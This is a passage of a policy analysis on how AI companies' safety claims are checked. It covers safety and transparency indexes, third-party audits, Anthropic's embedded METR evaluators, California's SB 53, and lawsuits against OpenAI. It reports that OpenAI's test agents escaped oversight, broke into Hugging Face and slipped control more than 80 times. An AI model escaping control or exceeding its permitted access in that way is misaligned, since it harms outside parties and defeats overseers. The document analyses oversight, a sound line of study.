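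The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. A company can therefore weaken its promises and still rank first, which makes sense if the reviewers were mainly comparing the quality of the current documents.

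Other findings were that no company had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

### Recomputing the scores

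The Institute publishes the numerical value of each letter grade, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. If the six domains count equally, Anthropic's score should be (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55, but the Institute gives 2.66. OpenAI's should be (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) ÷ 6 = 2.10, but the Institute gives 2.28.

The likely reason is that the Institute averages the exact domain scores but rounds the letters down when it prints them. It rounds overall grades down too. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet the table shows a C+. If the domain letters are also rounded down, Anthropic's are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, and OpenAI's with any from 2.10 to just under 2.45. All nine companies' published scores fall within their ranges, so there is no sign of hidden weights.

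Rounding matters for the headlines. The Institute stressed that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic missed a B- by only 0.04. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it missed the C+ boundary by 0.02, which is far too little to show that its conduct got worse.

The order of the leaders is much more robust. By letter grade, Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI in every domain, and OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind in every domain, so almost any choice of weights would leave the top three in the same order. The exception would be a scheme that gave nearly all the weight to risk assessment, where the Institute says OpenAI is slightly ahead. Lower down, Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but averaging the published letter grades reverses their order.

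### Judgment and advocacy

The reviewers set their own weights and their grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means they agreed or were split between a B and a D. The Institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. If three did, and one had graded Anthropic a full letter higher in one domain, Anthropic's overall score would have risen by about 0.06, enough for a B-.

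Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several reviewers share the Institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. These concerns probably affect the existential safety grades most. The reviewers called Anthropic's plan in that domain "sensible but entirely inadequate", while a panel that thought the danger was remote might have given the same plan a B. Without that domain, the published letter grades would average 2.80 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI and 2.14 for Google DeepMind. The panel's views may therefore have lowered Anthropic's overall grade, but they don't explain the ranking.

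One of the ten indicators for information sharing is harder to defend. It records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that honestly says it disagrees has taken a political position the Institute dislikes, but it hasn't withheld any information.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the Index penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. This objection has some merit for safeguards that depend on monitoring users. But a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights, and has more reason to do so because it can't take them back. Releasing open weights also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework.

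### Disclosure, conduct and gaming

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey may not explain these rankings, because companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. xAI also had many other problems, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors. But the survey let companies fill gaps in the public record, so a company with good unpublished practices would have missed a chance to get credit for them by ignoring it.

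The Institute concedes that it can have trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume their official reports are true. Still, the Index reflects companies' conduct better than a score based only on what they publish. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

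The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to put pressure on companies' reputations, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. This is good news if companies respond by adopting better practices, but less so if they just write the documents that earn points. Reviewers even gave a little credit to companies without a safety framework for having signed relevant commitments. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition, which makes comparisons over time easier but also helps companies prepare for the assessment.

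Letting reviewers choose their own weights is useful because a company can't calculate how many points a new policy will earn. It also makes the grades impossible to reproduce. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each reviewer's grades anonymously, so that readers could at least see how much the grades differed.

### Two narrower rankings

The nonprofit SaferAI rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It asks whether a company has identified the risks systematically, set measurable limits, planned safeguards for when a model reaches those limits, and put someone in charge. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used the evidence SaferAI had collected, but left the scoring to its own panel. If the two rankings agree, that is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both teams judged the same documents using the same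 questions.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is more independent. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, covering areas such as training data, the models and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. Part of that fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

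Both indexes rank Anthropic above OpenAI and place xAI near the bottom. DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) also did badly on transparency, though the Safety Index ranked Alibaba above DeepSeek. The indexes differ most clearly on OpenAI, which came second on safety but did worse on transparency. Among the six companies that Stanford's team had scored every year since 2023, OpenAI and Meta had fallen from the top two places to the bottom two. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that got no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

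The disagreement is reasonable, because a company can test its models carefully while hiding how it built them. It also shows why nobody should treat a transparency score as a safety grade. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it is weak evidence of whether IBM's models are dangerous.

Companies are also cooperating less. The share that agreed to prepare a report for Stanford's index dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, though it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey the following spring.

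### What private access adds

An evaluator with access to a company's records can find mistakes that a reader of its reports would almost certainly miss. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report with access to some non-public material, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it based this conclusion partly on its own tests and said the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't good enough.

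Private figures can also change how a public statement sounds. In August, Anthropic claimed that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's claim was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told the public more.

Access also matters during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and it could already have caused harm. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during this earlier period, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it. Whether a model causes harm can also depend on things outside the model,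 such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs.

### The auditing proposal of January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for checks of this kind. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

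The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction. They would examine the whole company, since a safe model can become dangerous if the company guards it badly or ignores its own safety staff. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence their results justify.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
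|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The starting point for all frontier AI, and about the best of current practice |
| 2 | How the company manages its risks as a whole, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More about the company's systems, processes and risks, taking less for granted | Not yet feasible |
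| 4 | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

These levels are helpful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe audits of very different rigor. At the first two levels, a determined company could still mislead the auditor. The proposal also requires audit results to expire when the conditions behind them change. For example, a March audit may be out of date if the company releases a new model in April.

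To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships with companies. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction. Because an auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticize it, Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

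### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An audit makes models safer only if the company fixes the problems found. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, examines how often companies have publicly fixed such problems. The researchers counted 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026.

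They then narrowed these to 211 findings that were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a hazard of the kind companies' own safety frameworks describe. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding.

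The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little better, with 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could trace into policy and only one case that involved binding action.

A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or fixed it publicly without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded, so the 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored that many warnings. Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix could help an attacker and admitting a flaw could help someone suing them. But companies often advertise their work with outside testers, so it is odd that they rarely say what they changed as a result.

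The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. An AI company could voluntarily adopt a simple version by answering every serious finding within, say, 60 days. Its answer would state that it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it, or disagreed with the finding, but would not have to describe the fix.

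### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

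Anthropic quickly kept at least the first part of this commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team this access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and desks.

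Three pieces of work show that Anthropic's agreements with METR have changed considerably in a short time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the oldest terms.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misaligned models | The internal Risk Report only | Anything, including the whole review, though it removed nothing |
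| Assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could say so and could state its main conclusions |
| Work under the October arrangement | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Only information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them |

The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it. An evaluator who knows that a company can block a review may soften the criticism without being asked. Giving up the veto is a riskier concession for a company with much to hide, so a company that does it gives modest evidence that it has little to hide.

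METR's acceleration assessment shows the uses and limits of this sort of access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Even with private access to the data, evaluators may still disagree about what it means.

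Other frontier developers have made similar commitments, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which evaluates models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Secrecy

Much of what an auditor learns has to stay private. Anthropic's reason for heavily redacting the acceleration assessment was that the evidence could help competitors. That reason is respectable, especially to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But it also means, awkwardly, that the case for hiding evidence about the speed of AI research gets stronger as the evidence gets better.

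In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR, so she was partly setting a standard for her own employer. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI are too vague to verify. In her view, outsiders should first investigate the risk as scientists would. If evaluators publish only a verdict, other companies can't copy good practices, independent scientists can't join the debate, and nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

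Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's partial solution was to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so that readers would know where the gaps were. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A board member who reads it can ask why management disagrees with the auditor, even if the public can't.

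Companies also worry that evaluators will leak secrets or be targeted by hackers. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and matched different kinds of access to the security risks they create and ways to reduce them. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model doesn't need the same precautions as one who handles its weights. The risk justifies limiting what each evaluator can see, but it's a poor reason to refuse all access, since AI companies already trust thousands of employees with sensitive information.

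### Cost and the supply of auditors

The cost of independent audits seems manageable for businesses with billions of dollars in revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks for this estimate, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Repeating that work four times a year at six companies would take about 14 full-time people. A proper audit would cover much more than the pace of research and might take several times as many people. The companies would also have to spend time on interviews and records.

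Finding qualified auditors is much harder. An auditor has to understand how frontier models work and how tests of them go wrong, and most people with that knowledge work for the AI companies or could earn far more there. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators may also test a model alone and miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

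The field is small, and the people in it seem to know one another. Three people from METR, two from SaferAI, one of the Index's reviewers and one of the Belfer researchers helped write the January proposal. This overlap is fine for a research paper, but it would be a problem if the same few people designed the audits, carried them out and judged whether they had worked.

Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, letting organizations pool their specialists, and giving legal protection to people who do safety research in good faith. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies. These measures will take time, and some conflict with each other. For example, a waiting period for people leaving AI companies would make auditors more independent but even scarcer.

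### Capture

Gyges (2026) makes the bluntest criticism of the Anthropic arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

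METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its findings also suggest independence, since it questioned Anthropic's evidence in one review and Anthropic's position on an early warning threshold in another. But an honest evaluator can still share the assumptions of friends at the company. An evaluator who believes, as Anthropic's staff do, that careful companies should keep building frontier models may never ask whether the company should stop.

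Funding creates a similar problem across the industry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish with their models. The developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators kept appearing, and some received funding from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies. A company should have to show that its model is safe, but once evaluators are involved, people may expect them to show that it is dangerous. This can happen, and a clean report from a weak test could do real harm. The risk is smaller if auditors check the company's own argument for safety, because a bad argument then fails the audit even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

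Using several evaluators with different funding and backgrounds would reduce the risk of capture, and Anthropic has started by choosing a biosecurity group and a consulting firm as well as METR. But Anthropic chose all of them and could withdraw their access, though this would be conspicuous and would lead people to ask what the evaluators had found. For now, an AI company can dismiss evaluators because it dislikes their questions, a power that banks don't have over their supervisors.

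## Laws and agreements that make statements enforceable

An AI company cannot dismiss a court the way it can dismiss its evaluators. A published statement can become legally enforceable because a law requires the company to follow its own policy, because the company has signed an agreement with a public official, or because misleading people is already illegal. OpenAI faced accusations on all three grounds in 2026.

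### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, titled *Artificial intelligence models*, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework on its website explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

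The company must then comply with its framework. It can still rewrite the document, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise, so a company with a weak framework can still comply fully with the law.

The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, or whether they are following their frameworks. "Materially" means that the error has to be important. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators added an exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

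According to the same analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company can face a penalty for failing to publish a framework, failing to follow one, or making a banned statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

OpenAI took in about $1 million in revenue every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company that stood to gain much by breaking its framework would hardly notice a fine of that size, unless a court found many separate violations. The bad publicity from a proven breach would probably hurt the company more. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the law's main provisions. These may do more good than the fines, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its own rules.

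### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

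OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

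Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

That last argument is the strongest, because a company that interprets its own rule just when it needs a lenient reading invites suspicion, even if its interpretation is right. But a court would have to decide what the framework meant, and an ambiguous framework gives the company a decent defense. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, ten months later, California did not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53.

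### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

California's biggest case against OpenAI relies on older laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the July attack in which its agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it had ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents were getting out. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

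Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order forcing the company to change its practices (Lecher, 2026, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Similar incidents elsewhere might make the security failure more understandable, but they wouldn't make a claim of constant oversight true. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

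The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. One plausible reason is that SB 53 is about catastrophes, and a break-in that injured nobody may not qualify. Another is that the Unfair Competition Law covers any unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practice and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted every misled customer as a violation, 400 customers would be enough to reach SB 53's maximum. A practice can also be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another law, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

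The state has more power to demand evidence than any evaluator a company invites in, though a company can resist. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company responded mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents.

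The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Its case doesn't depend on anything OpenAI had published. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

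### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they may have to publish only a summary or nothing at all. The European regulator can therefore see more than the public in California can, while the European public may see less. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has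 been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $800 million for OpenAI at its second-quarter revenue rate. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

A company can also bind itself by contract. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it needed California and Delaware not to object while it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. On October 27 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta. Unlike the pledges that companies made at the White House, this one is binding. Its main conditions were:

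- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the business and appoints its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not investors' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and can require changes, up to stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the board of the business, and within a year the foundation must have a second director who doesn't either.

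OpenAI agreed to these conditions to get something that only the two states could give. That makes them more credible than a policy it could rewrite alone, because the other party must agree to any release, as with the bet in Schelling's house-buyer example. However, only public officials can enforce the memorandum, and they may prefer not to. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal.

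The *OpenAI Report Card*, written for the deal's first anniversary by critics who have opposed its terms, grades OpenAI on its intent as well as its compliance. The critics' main complaints look different when compared with the deal's conditions.

| Condition | Critics' complaint | Evidence of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only the foundation, within a year | OpenAI waited until the last minute, and nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards | No. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on September 9, nearly seven weeks early |
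| Only the mission counts on safety | Directors who sit on both boards also have to think about investors | Not by itself. The memorandum allows the overlap, and a breach would appear in the reasons for particular decisions |
| A properly staffed safety committee | OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams | Unclear. The condition is about the committee, whose staffing outsiders can't see |
| The same mission for the foundation and the business | OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission | Not by itself. The critics don't identify a condition that this broke |

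The complaint about safety teams is also partly out of date. The critics write in their summary that OpenAI dissolved the four teams "since" its restructuring, but their longer account includes the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, which OpenAI broke up in 2024, before it signed anything. OpenAI closed at most two of the teams after that. The complaint still deserves an answer, because one of those two was the Preparedness team, which the critics say OpenAI dissolved just before the Hugging Face attack.

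The critics have a stronger argument when they say that OpenAI met the minimum requirement on directors without making the board much more independent. Nine people who oversee both the charity and the business are unlikely to overrule themselves often. But Bonta accepted that arrangement when he could have asked for more, so their objection is mainly to the memorandum.

The most important condition is the committee's power to stop a release. The one obvious occasion to use it came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short on safety, but OpenAI hasn't shown publicly that the committee made the decision. This power would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

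### Who can enforce a mission

The memorandum gives OpenAI's mission an enforcer that the missions of Anthropic and Google lack. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared the three companies to see whether their legal structures affected what they did. All three say they exist to benefit humanity. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lévesque concluded that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, largely because training AI is so expensive that they constantly need investors.

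Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms counts against Lévesque's doubts, at least for one decision, but the law on public benefit corporations gives them some support. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, directors must balance stockholders' returns against the company's stated benefit and the interests of people it affects. Only stockholders can sue if directors get the balance wrong, even though the beneficiary in Anthropic's charter is "humanity".

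A stockholder who wants to sue must also hold, alone or with others, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. For a company worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion, so listing the company lets far more people bring a case. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. An investor who sues over a weak safety measure would also often be asking the company to earn less.

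A company's mission is nearly unenforceable in court unless a public official can rely on a separate agreement or power. Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who take the mission seriously, which may do more than a lawsuit could, but outsiders can't force the trustees to do so.

### Factual claims and puffery

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against businesses that mislead consumers, even without a safety framework or an agreement. But courts distinguish factual claims from puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We build AI responsibly" is probably puffery, while "Staff monitored every test of this model" is a factual claim that someone with the records could disprove if it were false.

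Whether a statement is generic or specific can decide a case. When investors sued the insurer Cigna over statements about its commitment to following the rules, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the statements were too generic to rely on. Investors in the coal company Massey Energy sued after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Massey had praised its safety record and published accident rates that the investors said were false. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

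Many statements in this field fall between these examples. OpenAI's alleged assurance of constant oversight is specific enough to test. "Robust monitoring", another phrase in Bonta's complaint, is closer to puffery, though a court may read it together with more concrete claims. A promise about the future isn't false just because the company later fails to keep it, but it can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it.

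For example, if someone claimed that OpenAI had deceived the public with its 2023 pledge of computing power, OpenAI's best defense would be the ambiguity over what "20%" referred to. A later statement that the company had already set aside the compute would be much easier to test, because it would be about whether something had happened.

Officials are increasingly willing to use these laws against AI companies. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General led a coalition of 15 states that said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection laws. The *Report Card* notes that in October the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from both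 OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation proves nothing about either company, but it can uncover internal records that show whether a public statement was true.

### Selling shares to the public

A company takes on more legal risk when it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has been preparing to do. The company must describe its business and main risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the filing contains an important false statement, or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

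The possible damages are much larger than the penalties under SB 53. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $70 when investors learn that a safety claim in the filing was false. The buyers have lost $3 billion, and the company might have to pay all of it unless it can show that something else caused the fall. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, but they have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a good reason to check the company's claims before the sale, which voluntary safety policies rarely provide.

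After listing, a company can also be liable for misleading investors in a blog post, an interview or a safety report, but investors have to show intent or recklessness. Companies also get some legal protection for forecasts labeled as forecasts and accompanied by specific warnings, though the main statute providing it doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

The stricter rules for filings make Anthropic's November statement about its threshold for automated research more credible than the same sentence would be in a blog post. But investor law protects people who lose money on shares, so a false statement about a danger to the public matters only if it would also matter to an investor. A company that honestly warned investors of a catastrophic risk would have complied with this law even if it did nothing about the risk.

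### How liability changes the wording

Laws that punish false statements can also discourage useful ones. A company's lawyers will see that "we monitor all internal tests" could cost the company millions if it were false, while "we are deeply committed to safe testing" probably couldn't. They may change "will" to "aim to", remove a date or advise against publishing anything. The law may therefore lead companies to publish statements that are safer for them but almost worthless to outsiders, because nobody can check them.

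SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework on specified subjects, so they can't stay silent altogether. But they can put as little as possible in the binding document and keep their more ambitious plans elsewhere. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework describes how the company handles risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from AI that sabotages work or escapes control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it.

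Because of this separation, a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of SB 53. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from the voluntary document. If the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but the law would have required the company to publish and justify the change within 30 days. The Midas Project's complaint, by contrast, concerned OpenAI's main safety policy, so OpenAI had to defend that policy's wording as a matter of law.

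There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally enforceable document. If every ambition became a legal duty, Anthropic would have good reason to drop the ambitious parts, and its Roadmap, which lists goals it might miss, would be among the first to be cut. But with two documents, readers may assume that the law enforces the stronger, voluntary one. Anthropic could reduce this risk with a table showing which promises appear in both documents and which are only voluntary.

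SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, including in a voluntary policy, so having two documents also doesn't protect a company that lies. Anthropic is free to miss a Roadmap goal, but it could face a penalty if it knowingly reported meeting a goal on protecting dangerous models when it hadn't.

So far, there is little evidence that liability has stopped the leading companies from publishing their priorities. Anthropic introduced its Roadmap after SB 53 took effect and kept recording missed dates while it prepared to sell shares. In February it moved from firm commitments to public goals, as a cautious lawyer would have recommended, but it had discussed similar changes since at least January 2025, months before SB 53 became law. A better test will come after the first large penalty or settlement, when outsiders can compare the companies' next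 frameworks with the current ones and count the specific promises that remain.

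## Policy positions compared with lobbying and political spending

AI companies also try to influence the laws that may bind them. In 2026, most of the leading companies asked the US government for some kind of oversight, but several had opposed particular bills in earlier years. When California was deciding on SB 53 in 2025, the legislature's analysts named only one frontier developer, Anthropic, as a supporter. OpenAI now says it has supported the law, but there is no record of it taking a public position before the vote.

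### What the companies ask for

Anthropic wrote its Advanced AI Framework (2026) mainly for the federal government. The framework proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

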